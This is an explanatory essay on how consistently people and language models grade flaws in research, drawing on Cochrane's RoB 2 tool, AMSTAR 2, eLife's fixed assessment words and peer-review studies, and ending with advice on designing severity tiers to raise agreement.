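Medicine also grades flaws with narrow questions and fixed rules, and one team measured agreement before and after writing instructions for answering the questions. A *systematic review* gathers the trials of a treatment and weighs their results together. Its authors must judge how much each trial's flaws could have distorted its result, since a useless treatment can look effective in a badly run trial. The most widely used tool for this comes from Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews. Sterne, Savović and colleagues introduced the current version in *RoB 2* (2019), partly because users found parts of the original confusing and agreed only moderately when applying it.

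### One trial through one domain

Cochrane applies the risk-of-bias tool RoB 2 to a single numerical result rather than a whole trial, because deaths may be counted reliably and pain measured badly in the same trial. The tool covers five *domains*: the randomization process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. Reviewers answer 22 *signalling questions* with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. A flowchart for each domain converts the answers into a grade of low risk, some concerns or high risk, treating "probably yes" the same as "yes". Reviewers may overrule the flowchart.

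Suppose someone tests the breathing course again, this time in a randomised trial. Sixty volunteers take the course and 60 wait. After eight weeks they all rate their own anxiety on a questionnaire, and an assistant who doesn't know the groups collects the forms. The domain on measuring the outcome then works like this:

| Signalling question | Answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Was the method of measurement inappropriate? | No, the questionnaire is a standard one | Next question |
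| Could measurement have differed between the groups? | No, everyone got the same form in the same week | Next question |
| Did the people assessing the outcome know who took the course? | Yes, the volunteers assessed themselves | Next question |
| Could that knowledge have influenced the assessment? | No | Low risk |
| | Yes | Next question |
| Is it likely that it did? | Probably no | Some concerns |
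| | Probably yes | High risk |

Three reviewers who agree on the first three answers can still reach three different grades. The last question is the hardest because a trial report seldom shows how much the volunteers' hopes for the course affected their own answers. With the flowchart, reviewers still judge severity here, but they do it by deciding what counts as "likely".

Reviewers also disagree in practice about the question before it. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, had three experienced reviewers grade 40 trials that Cochrane reviews had already graded. When patients rated their own symptoms and only the staff did not know which group each patient was in, some Cochrane authors answered "no" to this question and the three reviewers answered "yes". The reviewers and the Cochrane authors gave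 the same grade for measurement in 67.5% of trials, their lowest rate of agreement in any domain.

The worst domain normally sets the overall grade. *Effectiveness of intraoral splints in the treatment of migraine and tension‐type headache* states the one exception in full: "some concerns" in several domains can add up to high risk if together they substantially lower confidence in the result. The rule gives no specific number of domains.

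Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, published the grades that their own three-person panel agreed on for 50 trials. Among trials with no high-risk domain, the panel gave an overall "high" to all three that had at least three domains with some concerns, and an overall "some concerns" to all 11 that had two. A team that required only two such domains for an overall "high" would have given that grade to those 11 from the same domain grades.

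Overall ratings can also match when the concerns behind them differ. For four of the 50 trials, the panel and the original meta-analysis both gave an overall rating of "some concerns", but for entirely different domains.

### Four raters and an instruction document

In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently grade one outcome from each of 70 randomly chosen trials. The raters had substantial experience with systematic reviews and followed the official guidance, but they had not practiced together beforehand.

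Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved*, then followed four raters on a single Cochrane review of cannabis for people with multiple sclerosis. The raters graded 80 results from 16 trials, starting with five trials as a calibration exercise. *Reliability and applicability of RoB 2* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues) gives the domain figures for those five trials. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

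| | 2020 study, 70 trials | Cannabis review, first 5 trials, before instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Deviations from treatment | 0.04 (effect of assignment), 0.21 (effect of adherence) | −0.15 |
| Missing data | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Measurement | 0.22 to 0.30 | −0.24 |
| Selective reporting | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Overall | 0.16 | −0.15 |
| Average time | 28 minutes per outcome | 168.5 minutes per trial |

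The domain on deviations has two versions because some reviews examine the effect of assigning patients to a treatment and others the effect of patients sticking to it. The overall kappa was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). The raters blamed their disagreements on the wording of the questions, unfamiliar terms and their own poor knowledge of the trials' subjects.

After the calibration exercise, the cannabis team wrote a document that explained how to answer each signalling question for this treatment and condition. The exercise and the document together took about 40 hours. With the document, the overall kappa was 0.11 for the first five trials and 0.42 for the other 11. Agreement in individual domains still ranged from none to almost perfect. The average time fell to 41 minutes per trial. The trials averaged five results each, so this is about 8 minutes per result, down from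 34.

These figures come from a before-and-after comparison with no control group, the same flaw as in the original breathing study. The rise from −0.15 to 0.11 is easier to interpret because the raters assessed the same five trials both times. But they had discussed those trials between the two ratings and could remember their decisions, and they still agreed barely more than chance would predict.

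The larger rise, from 0.11 to 0.42, occurred between two sets of trials that the raters graded with the same document, so the document alone can't explain it. The 11 later trials may have been easier to grade. They may also have varied more in quality, which tends to raise kappa as it does an ICC. Or the raters may have needed practice before the document helped them.

Practice alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve agreement. *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, by Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, reported an overall kappa of 0.27 and an average time of 34 minutes per trial for the first 30 trials of the 2020 study. For all 70 trials, the figures were 0.16 and 28 minutes. The last 40 must therefore have taken about 24 minutes each, and agreement on them was probably lower than on the first 30. So practice could explain much of the time saved in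 the cannabis review, but it is a weaker explanation for the better agreement.

In a small review, the time saved may be less than the time spent on the exercise. Even if the document accounts for the entire saving, a rater who put 40 hours into the exercise would need to rate about 19 trials to save that much time.

The comparison also doesn't show that the later grades were more accurate. If a document told raters to answer "no" to the question about influence whenever the staff didn't know who was in which group, all four would agree that the breathing trial was low risk, even though that grade is doubtful.

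Raters outside the team may also read the same questions differently. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared the two groups' grades on the original Cochrane tool for 109 physical therapy trials and found an overall kappa of 0.02. With RoB 2, the members of Gandhi's panel agreed with one another at a weighted kappa of 0.56 before they settled their differences, but the panel's final grades agreed with the original authors' grades at only 0.36. The mock NIH panels showed the same pattern, with good agreement within each panel and none between panels.

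### AMSTAR 2 and flaws named critical in advance

AMSTAR 2 is a checklist of 16 questions for grading systematic reviews themselves. Its designers decided beforehand that seven of the questions concern critical flaws. These ask whether the authors wrote a protocol before starting, searched the literature adequately, justified the studies they excluded, assessed risk of bias properly, combined the results soundly, took bias into account when interpreting them, and checked for unpublished studies. As *Acupuncture for Primary Dysmenorrhea* explains, a rule then sets the overall confidence in the review:

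| Weaknesses found | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| At most one, noncritical | High |
| Two or more, all noncritical | Moderate |
| One critical | Low |
| Two or more critical | Critically low |

This means raters only have to check whether there is a protocol, without judging how severe a problem its absence is.

Raters can still disagree about whether a flaw is present. In *A comparison of two assessment tools used in overviews of systematic reviews*, three raters applied AMSTAR 2 to 31 reviews. Their median agreement (AC1) was 0.61 over all 16 questions, 0.65 over the seven critical questions, and 0.55 over the other nine. Agreement was highest on whether the review lists its excluded studies (0.97) and whether it had a protocol (0.93), which a rater can look up. It was much lower on whether the authors took bias into account in their interpretation (0.52) and whether they explained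 differences between studies satisfactorily (0.19).

The question of whether the authors had reported their conflicts of interest didn't fit that pattern, with an AC1 of only 0.34. Skewed ratings may also have raised the highest values.

The rule magnifies some disagreements and hides others. If one rater finds no weaknesses in a review and another finds only an inadequate search, their overall grades are high and low, two levels apart. As with the decision trees for software vulnerabilities, one answer can change the outcome. But once both raters have found two critical flaws, their other disagreements cannot change the grade. Raters could therefore show excellent agreement on the overall grades of a set of poor reviews. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* reports kappas of 0.88 to 1.00 for AMSTAR 2 between pairs of reviewers on one team. Those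 values are little evidence of how a second team would grade the same reviews.

Naming critical flaws in advance also makes some ratings less accurate. A review with no protocol and no list of excluded studies gets the lowest grade even if its conclusion is right, and a rater who follows the rule can't judge those omissions harmless in a particular review.

### Language models and RoB 2

Gandhi's team and Huang, Lai and colleagues each compared a human consensus with a language model and with a separate group of humans. Gandhi's team tested OpenAI's o3 on their 50 trials and report linearly weighted kappas. Huang, Lai and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their 40 trials and report percent agreement. Where the table gives two percentages, the first is for the effect of assignment and the second for adherence.

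| | o3 and panel | Original authors and panel | Claude and reviewers | Cochrane and reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 0.43 | 0.63 | 85% | 80% |
| Deviations from treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 | 65%, 55% | 85%, 95% |
| Missing data | 0.36 | 0.31 | 84% | 85% |
| Measurement | 0.29 | 0.12 | 76% | 68% |
| Selective reporting | 0.37 | 0.22 | 94% | 78% |
| Overall | 0.23 | 0.36 | 65%, 70% | 85%, 100% |

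In both studies, the model came about as close to the consensus as other people did on missing data, and closer on measurement and selective reporting. It did worse than people on deviations from treatment and on the overall grade. The differences in Gandhi's study are uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap in every row.

The comparison in the other study favours Claude. Huang, Lai and colleagues had refined Claude's instructions on six further trials until its answers matched their reviewers' grades satisfactorily, so Claude, unlike the Cochrane authors, had something like the cannabis team's document. The reviewers also read only the main text of each trial report, to match what Claude could use.

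The o3 model was somewhat harsher than Gandhi's panel. It rated 34% of trials high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original authors. o3 and the panel gave different overall grades to 27 trials. o3 gave the higher-risk grade in 18 of them, but a split of 18 to 9 could easily arise by chance.

Studies that compare models only with published grades report very different levels of agreement. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 trials and found overall kappas from 0.06 for o3 to 0.13 for Gemini Flash 2.0. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias*, Nagao and Kawakita found kappas of 0.36 to 0.40 for ChatGPT-5 on 180 trials in obstetrics and gynaecology. ChatGPT-5 matched the published grades for 69% to 80% of trials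 in the first four domains, but no model exceeded 51% on selective reporting.

Nagao and Kawakita suspect that the models failed there because they couldn't check trial registries. But missing documents don't explain the low overall agreement that Nyrhi and colleagues found. When they inserted the human grade for selective reporting wherever a protocol was missing, o3's overall kappa stayed at 0.05.

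Percentage agreement can overstate a model's accuracy when most trials are sound. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) had o3-mini-high grade 29 trials twice and compared only whether each grade was low risk or something worse. The model matched the Cochrane authors on 73.1% of domain grades in one run and 75.9% in the other. By the published counts, a rater who answered "low risk" every time would have matched them on 78.6%.

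In 55 of the 74 disagreements, the model had extracted the same key facts as the Cochrane authors but interpreted them differently. The other 19 came from differences in the facts they extracted.

Models also give grades that do not follow from their own answers. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, asked models to answer the signalling questions and grade each domain, then checked whether the grade matched the one the flowchart gives for those answers. The grades matched in 79% of cases for both GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For deviations from treatment, the three models' grades matched in only 48% to 58% of cases.

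Software can apply the flowchart instead. In the *AutoForest* (2026) system, the model answers the questions and the official algorithm sets the grade. When Huang, Lai and colleagues did this with Claude's answers, agreement with their reviewers on deviations rose from 55% to 95% for trials about adherence. But the reviewers had graded 19 of those 20 trials high risk, so always answering "high" would also have scored 95%. For trials about assignment, where the grades varied more, agreement rose only from 65% to 67.5%.

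People also disagree about the answers that go into the flowchart. In *ROBOTO2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025), two experts independently answered the signalling questions for 20 trials of treatments for children. Their kappa was 0.40, even though both used a tool that showed them a language model's suggested answers.

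## eLife's fixed vocabulary for judging papers

The life-sciences journal eLife has standardized the words that reviewers use to express a grade, whereas the cannabis team wrote instructions for reaching one. Since January 2023, eLife has published every paper it sends out for review, without deciding afterwards whether to accept or reject it. Each paper appears with its reviews and a short "eLife Assessment", which the editor and reviewers write together. They normally choose a word from each of two ordered lists, one for the importance of the findings and one for the strength of the evidence.

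| Word | Official definition | Share of uses in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| *Findings* | | |
| Landmark | "profound implications that are expected to have widespread influence" | 0.2% |
| Fundamental | "substantially advance our understanding of major research questions" | 6.9% |
| Important | "theoretical or practical implications beyond a single subfield" | 43.3% |
| Valuable | "theoretical or practical implications for a subfield" | 35.6% |
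| Useful | "focused importance and scope" | 13.8% |
| *Evidence* | | |
| Exceptional | "exemplary use of existing approaches that establish new standards for a field" | 0.2% |
| Compelling | "methods, data and analyses more rigorous than the current state-of-the-art" | 13.5% |
| Convincing | "appropriate and validated methodology in line with current state-of-the-art" | 24.3% |
| Solid | "methods, data and analyses broadly support the claims with only minor weaknesses" | 32.5% |
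| Incomplete | "main claims are only partially supported" | 26.3% |
| Inadequate | "methods, data and analyses do not support the primary claims" | 3.2% |

These words are used to grade whole papers, not single objections, but the evidence list is close to a reversed severity scale. "Solid" allows only minor weaknesses, while "inadequate" means that the weaknesses leave the main claims unsupported.

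Before 2023, editors and reviewers had summarized more than 2,000 preprints in their own words. eLife took the most common expressions from those summaries and fixed their meanings to convey reviewers' views "in a clear and consistent manner". It also wanted to tell readers more than the fact that a paper had appeared in eLife. According to *Peer review without gatekeeping*, the 2022 editorial that announced the change, non-experts should be able to understand the assessments.

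### Eleven words on a slider

In *An empirical appraisal of eLife's assessment vocabulary* (PLOS Biology, 2024), Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues questioned whether readers would recognize the intended order of eLife's terms. "Useful", "valuable" and "important" differ in how widely a finding matters, while "fundamental" and "landmark" differ in how much it matters. None of the words for rating findings are negative.

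The researchers recruited 301 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. All but 14 said they had a doctorate, and about a third had studied life sciences or biomedicine. The researchers excluded another 160 respondents, mostly for failing an attention check.

Each participant read 21 one-sentence descriptions of imaginary studies and rated each study's importance or strength of support on a slider from 0 to 100. Eleven descriptions used eLife's words. The other ten used a more uniform wording that the researchers devised, from "very high importance" to "very low importance" and from "very strong support" to "very weak support", with "moderate" in the middle. Participants saw the phrases one at a time in random order, without definitions. The researchers checked whether each person's ratings matched the intended order of the phrases.

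| | eLife's words | Uniform wording |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: participants with the intended order | 59 (20%) | 188 (62%) |
| Importance: different orders | 55 | 8 |
| Strength: participants with the intended order | 45 (15%) | 201 (67%) |
| Strength: different orders | 34 | 10 |

This is a strict test, since one reversed pair counts as a failure. Most participants who got eLife's order wrong had reversed only one or two pairs, out of ten possible pairs for importance and 15 for strength. The extra word on eLife's strength scale also made its order harder to match. (Hardwicke and colleagues attach this warning to the importance scale by mistake. Both importance scales have five phrases, so that comparison is the fairer one.)

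The ratings show which words caused the trouble. The range in brackets covers the middle half of the participants.

| Findings | Median rating | Evidence | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark | 94 (86–98) | Exceptional | 95 (90–98) |
| Fundamental | 83 (70–90) | Compelling | 80 (70–86) |
| Important | 72 (66–80) | Convincing | 75 (65–81) |
| Valuable | 70 (60–80) | Solid | 74 (65–82) |
| Useful | 60 (50–70) | Incomplete | 20 (10–30) |
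| | | Inadequate | 10 (5–20) |

Participants treated "important" and "valuable" as almost interchangeable, and did the same with "convincing" and "solid". On the strength scale, 45 participants gave the intended order, and 44 differed from it only by putting "solid" above "convincing". Accepting either order of those two words would raise the share of correct orders from 15% to 30%, still less than half the share for the uniform wording.

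eLife's editors rely heavily on these four words. "Important" and "valuable" made up 79% of the words they chose for findings in the first year, and "convincing" and "solid" made up 57% of those for evidence.

Some of the errors must come from careless or imprecise use of the slider. A third of participants misordered the uniform strength scale, mostly by one place, and it is hard to believe that any of them thinks "very weak support" is stronger than "weak support". The same imprecision would have affected the ratings of eLife's words, perhaps more so because those ratings lie closer together.

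The uniform wording also differs from eLife's in that it repeats one noun with a graded adjective and covers the whole range from very low to very high. The experiment can't show how much each change helped.

Reviewers raised other objections before the data were collected, and Field and Chambers (2023) published them with their decision on the plan, *Understanding the validity of standardised language in research evaluation*. Štěpán Bahník pointed out that eLife's readers usually see one description, while the participants would see them all and could compare them. A scale with labels such as "75% support" and "100% support" would do very well in such a test, although a reader who saw only one of those labels might have no idea what it meant. In *Response to reviews*, published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, the researchers answered by putting 15 seconds of multiplication problems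 between the ratings to discourage comparison. That probably helped, but participants could still tell from the wording alone that "very strong" ranks above "strong", which is not true of "compelling" and "convincing".

Another reviewer, Veli-Matti Karhulahti, suggested that eLife may have meant its words as technical terms with new definitions. In that case, an experiment that left out the definitions would test something eLife never relied on. This defence is weak for readers, because eLife did not print the definitions in its assessments, but it is stronger for reviewers, who can consult them when choosing a word.

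### The scale on the page

Hardwicke and colleagues recommend printing the full scale beside each assessment with the chosen word highlighted, possibly with a numerical range for each word. They doubt a link to the definitions would be enough, because research on probability words found that most people don't look up the meanings. They also suggest showing each reviewer's own choice instead of a consensus.

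In a comment on Maier's (2024) article about the experiment in *Finding the right words to evaluate research*, eLife editor Albert Cardona disputed the premise that the words form a scale. As Cardona understood them, they do not, because how broadly a finding applies does not show how important it is, so a "useful" finding may turn out to be transformative and a "landmark" finding may turn out to be banal.

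The definitions of the three lower words support Cardona, but eLife's own usage does not. *How and why eLife selects papers for peer review* (Behrens, Dalal and colleagues, 2024), an editorial Cardona co-wrote, describes "a scale ranging from useful to landmark". eLife also lets readers filter papers by a minimum word for findings and for evidence, which makes sense only if the words have an order. Someone who filters for "convincing" or better will miss every "solid" paper, though many people would expect "solid" to be at least as good.

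eLife has since adopted something close to the main recommendation. A dropdown in each assessment now shows the chosen words and their definitions within the two full lists. eLife credits its redesign to user testing and does not mention the experiment. Readers open the dropdown 15 times as often as they followed the earlier link to more information, which fits the researchers' doubts about links. eLife has not published a test of whether those readers then understand the words better. The words themselves have stayed the same, and Rodgers and Pattinson, in eLife's 2026 review of its model, again describe both lists as scales.

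### The same opinion in different words

Reviewers who grade objections also have to choose a word for their opinion. Suppose two reviewers of the breathing study would both rate the missing control group 75 on a severity scale from 0 to 100. If one uses "critical" for scores of 80 and above and the other for scores of 70 and above, the first will write "major" and the second "critical". Kappa counts this as a disagreement even though they hold the same opinion.

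The opposite can happen with their next objection, which is about the wording of the questionnaire. The first reviewer rates its severity at 78 and the second at 62, but both write "major", so this counts as an agreement when kappa is calculated. Some of the agreement and some of the disagreement in a table of severity grades therefore come from the labels.

Hardwicke and colleagues did not test severity words, but the common ones look at least as easy to confuse as "convincing" and "solid":

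- "Major" can describe the damage to a conclusion or the work needed to repair it. Journals encourage the second meaning by asking for "major revisions".
- "Serious" has no agreed place above or below "major". A form that uses both leaves each reviewer to invent an order.
- "Significant" also has a statistical meaning, which is why Hardwicke and colleagues wrote "importance" in their own scale. In the Nature-family study it was the top level and covered any criticism that would help improve the paper.
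- "Critical" has a different definition in each scheme that uses it. If a systematic review doesn't list the studies it excluded, AMSTAR 2 calls that a critical flaw. By the definitions in PRISM, which count fuller documentation as editing, it would be minor.

A scale can also exaggerate disagreement by leaving out a level. eLife has no word for middling evidence, so two reviewers who would both rate a paper's evidence at 50 have to choose between "solid" and "incomplete", which readers place 54 points apart. These are the two most common words for evidence, together making up 59% of uses in the first year. eLife sends only final versions rated "solid" or better to Web of Science, a citation index, and estimated that this would leave out 7% of final versions. Reviewers may find this boundary the hardest on the scale to apply, even though readers will understand it better than any other.

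### Whether reviewers of one paper choose the same word

The experiment asked people to turn words into numbers, not to read a paper and pick a word, so it can't show how often two reviewers of the same paper would pick the same word. eLife appears to have the data to measure this, because reviewers choose terms during the review, before the joint assessment, according to *Rethinking how research is reviewed and published* (Behrens, Dalal and Harper, 2026). But the editorial compares only how often reviewers chose each term in different periods, and finds the distributions very similar. This doesn't show that reviewers agree on individual papers, since the distributions would also be similar if every reviewer chose terms at random in the same proportions.

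A single word often seems to fit a paper's evidence badly. Adamson, in *The eLife Model*, followed 2,402 papers from their first version to their final one and had to exclude 351 of them (15%) because the editors had used more than one word for the evidence. In one of eLife's sample assessments, some of the imaging data are "compelling" but the functional analyses are "inadequate". Two reviewers who agreed about both parts could still choose different words if they had to pick only one for that paper.

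In the other 2,051 papers, the word for evidence improved after revision in 43.8% of cases and the word for findings in 20.3%. We would expect roughly this if the words reflect changes in the papers, since new experiments can more easily strengthen the evidence than make the question more important. We can learn little about agreement from these changes, because the people who choose the word after revision know the earlier one.

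The closest substitute is *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?* (Thelwall and Hołyst, 2023), which compared the first two reviewers' grades for theoretical papers in SciPost Physics. The journal asks for separate grades on six-point scales. The ICC was 0.36 for originality, 0.39 for significance and 0.40 for rigour, close to the average of 0.34 for journal reviewers' ratings in general. Across these grades, the two reviewers agreed exactly or differed by one point 86% of the time.

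Agreement on rigour was hardly better than agreement on significance, although rigour seems more objective. Earlier studies that Thelwall and Hołyst cite also show no consistent gap. At *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, the ICC was 0.33 for significance and 0.27 for methods and results. At an interdisciplinary conference, it was 0.17 for significance and 0.21 for soundness.

Thelwall and Hołyst think the differences probably arise mainly because reviewers have no common set of papers to compare against, though they didn't measure this. They note that ICC studies don't report whether reviewers interpreted the scale in the same way.

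Correcting for each reviewer's leniency barely reduced disagreement at the Norwegian funders, which is some evidence against a large effect of this kind. The two findings may both be right, because a grant reviewer who scores many applications to one funder can learn what its grades mean, while a journal reviewer may grade a single paper and never see how others used the scale. Rescaling also can't correct for a reviewer who uses "major" to mean damage to the conclusion in one review and the amount of repair work in the next.

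## What the cases share, and how to design tiers that raise agreement

The table compares the main results. eLife has not published figures on whether its reviewers choose the same word, so the table uses grades from the journal SciPost Physics instead.

| Items | Graders | Tiers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 funded NIH applications | 43 reviewers | 9 | ICC, one reviewer | 0 |
| 882 NeurIPS papers | Two committees per paper | 2 | Kappa | 0.34 |
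| 743 criticisms of Nature-family papers | Two scientists per paper | 3 | Kappa (AC1) | 0.31 (0.44) |
| Flaws in 25 machine-learning papers | An LLM judge and 15 researchers | 2 | Kappa | 0.33 |
| Complaints about 30 papers without planted errors | Pairs of LLM judges | 2 | Correlation | 0.32–0.58 |
| Four security issues | 59 people, each nine months apart | 5 | Exact agreement | 57% |
| 1,868 software vulnerabilities | Claude and security firms | 4 | Kappa | 0.78 |
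| 70 clinical trials, before any instruction document | Four raters | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.16 |
| Significance of physics papers | Two reviewers per paper | 6 | ICC, one reviewer | 0.39 |

Many of these figures are not comparable. On papers without planted errors, the LLM judges decided whether complaints were valid, not how severe they were. The NeurIPS figure is for committees, which pool several opinions, so it overstates agreement between individual reviewers.

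Selection explains much of both the highest and lowest results. The NIH applications were all strong, and Claude had rated most of the vulnerabilities high or critical. The security firms had probably also seen Claude's grades.

An ICC also gives more credit for near misses than an ordinary kappa does. Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer point out in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* (1985) that an ICC for agreement is the same as a kappa with quadratic weights. Those weights can raise kappa a good deal on six tiers but make no difference on two.

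Even within one set of reviews, the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Reviewers in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* agreed more often on whether to fund weak applications than strong ones, yet the average gap between their scores was wider for the weak applications, which scored from 2.0 to 5.0, than for the strong ones, which scored from 1.0 to 1.9.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports that reviewers at a German journal agreed substantially on acceptance but not on rejection. The researchers recommend Gwet's AC1 or a similar measure over Cohen's kappa, and partly on that basis they question the common view that peer review is unreliable. Given how AC1 behaves when one category dominates, changing the statistic seems too little to overturn that view.

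In the two studies where graders chose severity tiers for single objections to papers, kappa is close to 0.3, whether the second grader is a person or a model. Two studies are too few to establish a general pattern, and their scales differ.

### Where the disagreement comes from

| Source | Sign in the data | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different problems noticed | Only one reviewer raises the objection | Two thirds of NeurIPS reviewers' claims did not appear in the other committee's reviews | Give all graders the same list |
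| Unclear labels | Disputes cluster between certain labels | Readers could not tell eLife's "convincing" from "solid" | Define the tiers and give examples |
| Missing context | Grades change when someone who knows the subject looks | Claude called a flaw critical and the software's maintainers called it low | Supply the facts, or record the assumption |
| Leniency | Most differences go one way | Llama-3.3-70B rated papers at least 1.5 points above human reviewers | Correct the grades from a checked sample |
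| Different weights | The same people disagree again in the same way | A statistician is always harsher about missing controls | Report both grades |
| Random scatter | A grader contradicts an earlier grade | People changed 43% of their vulnerability tiers after nine months | Average several grades |

The example for different weights is invented, because few studies can separate that source of disagreement from random scatter. The four-funder study by Hesselberg and colleagues uses three terms from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein for the same distinctions. *Level noise* is a judge's steady harshness or generosity, *pattern noise* is how a particular judge reacts to certain kinds of case, and *occasion noise* is how the same judge's decisions vary from day to day.

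Some graders have to score the same objections twice to separate pattern noise from occasion noise. The repeat scores also show how much agreement a better scale could achieve. If a grader's scores correlate at only 0.6 with their own scores two weeks later, the scores of two such graders will rarely correlate above 0.6, however well the graders understand the tiers.

Hesselberg and colleagues doubt that changing reviewers' behaviour alone would help much. They expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to help more, but the gains to still be small.

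### A separate grade for validity

By asking about correctness first, Kim and colleagues kept 129 disputed criticisms out of the severity comparison in the Nature-family study.

If the form had asked only about significance, and the scientists had put incorrect criticisms in the lowest level, exact agreement would have been about 55% instead of 60%. This estimate assumes that the other scientist used the lowest level for the disputed criticisms as often as for the rest. A separate validity question therefore improves the severity figures only slightly. It is more useful for identifying 129 disputes that someone might settle by checking the paper.

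Some funders also put a yes-or-no question before the score. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) studied reviewers at Foundation Dam, who first decided whether a proposal was eligible and then scored it from 1 to 10. Pairs of reviewers agreed on eligibility 83% to 93% of the time, though many would have agreed by chance because most proposals were eligible. For the scores, even the average of two reviewers had an ICC of only 0.28 to 0.40.

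### Tiers defined by consequence

The labels "major" and "minor" leave each grader to decide what matters. A scheme can instead define its tiers by whether the paper's conclusion still holds if the objection is right, and whether a repair would need new data. These questions are narrower, and a second person can check the answers.

There is little evidence that defining tiers by consequence and adding a rule for borderline cases raises agreement. The benchmark by Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues does both, but kappa between the judge and the researchers was only 0.33. Nobody had them grade the same flaws on a vaguer scale, so we don't know whether the definitions helped.

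Their definitions also combine two questions that can have different answers, because a flaw is critical if it either needs new experiments or changes a core claim. In the paper's worked example, a gap in a proof, a missing comparison with another method, and a missing test of one design choice are all critical. The gap could invalidate the theorem. The missing test needs an experiment, but the main result might hold whatever that experiment showed.

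Fixing an exaggerated title takes a one-line edit, which suggests a minor flaw, but the edit changes the paper's core claim, which suggests a critical one. Designers of a severity scheme should therefore specify whether the size of the fix or its effect on the core claim takes priority.

Narrow questions can also move a dispute instead of ending it, as the risk-of-bias raters found when they had to decide what was "likely".

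### Anchor examples and training

An *anchor example* is an objection with an agreed grade and a short explanation of that grade. Graders can compare a new objection with the anchors instead of relying on a definition alone. The evidence for anchors is indirect. In the cannabis review, agreement was better with the instruction document, but practice and easier trials may have contributed. In the vulnerability survey, many people gave an answer to the User Interaction question that contradicted a published example, so publishing examples doesn't help people who don't read them.

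The best-known training experiment included worked examples. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 public health professors to watch an 11-minute video or no video. The video explained each score on the NIH's nine-point scale, defined minor, moderate and major weaknesses, and had viewers score several sample proposals before showing the correct answers.

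All the professors then scored four one-sentence descriptions of proposals. One proposal was strong but had at least one moderate weakness, which the NIH scale defines as a 5. Another had some strengths but at least one major weakness, which the scale defines as a 7.

| | Video | No video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 74% | 35% |
| ICC (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.71–0.99) | 0.61 (0.32–0.96) |
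| Minutes spent reading the criteria | 6.1 | 4.2 |

The four descriptions came word for word from the NIH's scoring criteria, which the professors could not look at while they answered, so the study tested whether they remembered the scale. They did not have to read a proposal or decide whether a weakness was moderate or major, which is where severity judgements usually diverge. Sattler and colleagues call the result a probable best case. The ICCs are also very imprecise because there were only four items.

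Still, the score of 35% without training is notable because people who don't know what a 5 means can't use it consistently. The 46 professors who had served on review panels (19 on average) felt more familiar with the scale than the novices did, but they were no more accurate. Without the video, both groups scored the weaker proposals too generously.

The feedback trial at Foundation Dam, which used real proposals, was less encouraging. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues randomly divided 42 reviewers into two groups. One group received two reports comparing each reviewer's scores with the committee's, and the other received a single report on the committee as a whole.

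The average gap between two reviewers fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points with individual reports and from 2.0 to 1.8 with the general report. The two changes did not differ significantly, and in both groups half of the pairs were still more than one point apart. Every reviewer received a report, so the trial can't show whether feedback caused the improvement in both groups. But telling reviewers that they were harsher than their colleagues evidently did little to narrow the gap. The reports also gave them no guidance on how to weigh a particular weakness.

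Training should probably teach the scale first, since this takes little effort and seems to work, and then have people grade real objections and discuss where their grades differ. The objections used to measure agreement afterwards should be different ones.

### How many tiers

Cicchetti and colleagues simulated pairs of raters on scales with 2 to 100 tiers, with 200 items per run and 10,000 runs for each set of conditions. The ICC rose most between two and three tiers, kept rising up to seven, and then nearly levelled off. When the raters agreed exactly on 60% of items and their disagreements were balanced, the ICC was 0.54 with seven tiers and 0.59 with 100.

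This finding seems to favour seven severity tiers only because the simulation assumed the same rate of exact agreement however many tiers there were. Agreement of 60% is only slightly better than chance with two equally used tiers, where random grading would produce 50%, but far better than chance with seven, where it would produce 14%. Real graders would not keep agreeing exactly on 60% of objections if they had seven tiers instead of two.

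A different calculation keeps the graders' opinions the same and changes only the scale. Suppose two graders' underlying opinions are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and each grader uses all the tiers equally often.

| Tiers | Exact agreement | Kappa | Kappa with quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 24% | 0.11 | 0.47 |

As the number of tiers increases, exact agreement and ordinary kappa fall while weighted kappa rises, even though the graders' opinions are the same in every row. A longer scale records those opinions in more detail, but it also gives the graders more ways to differ.

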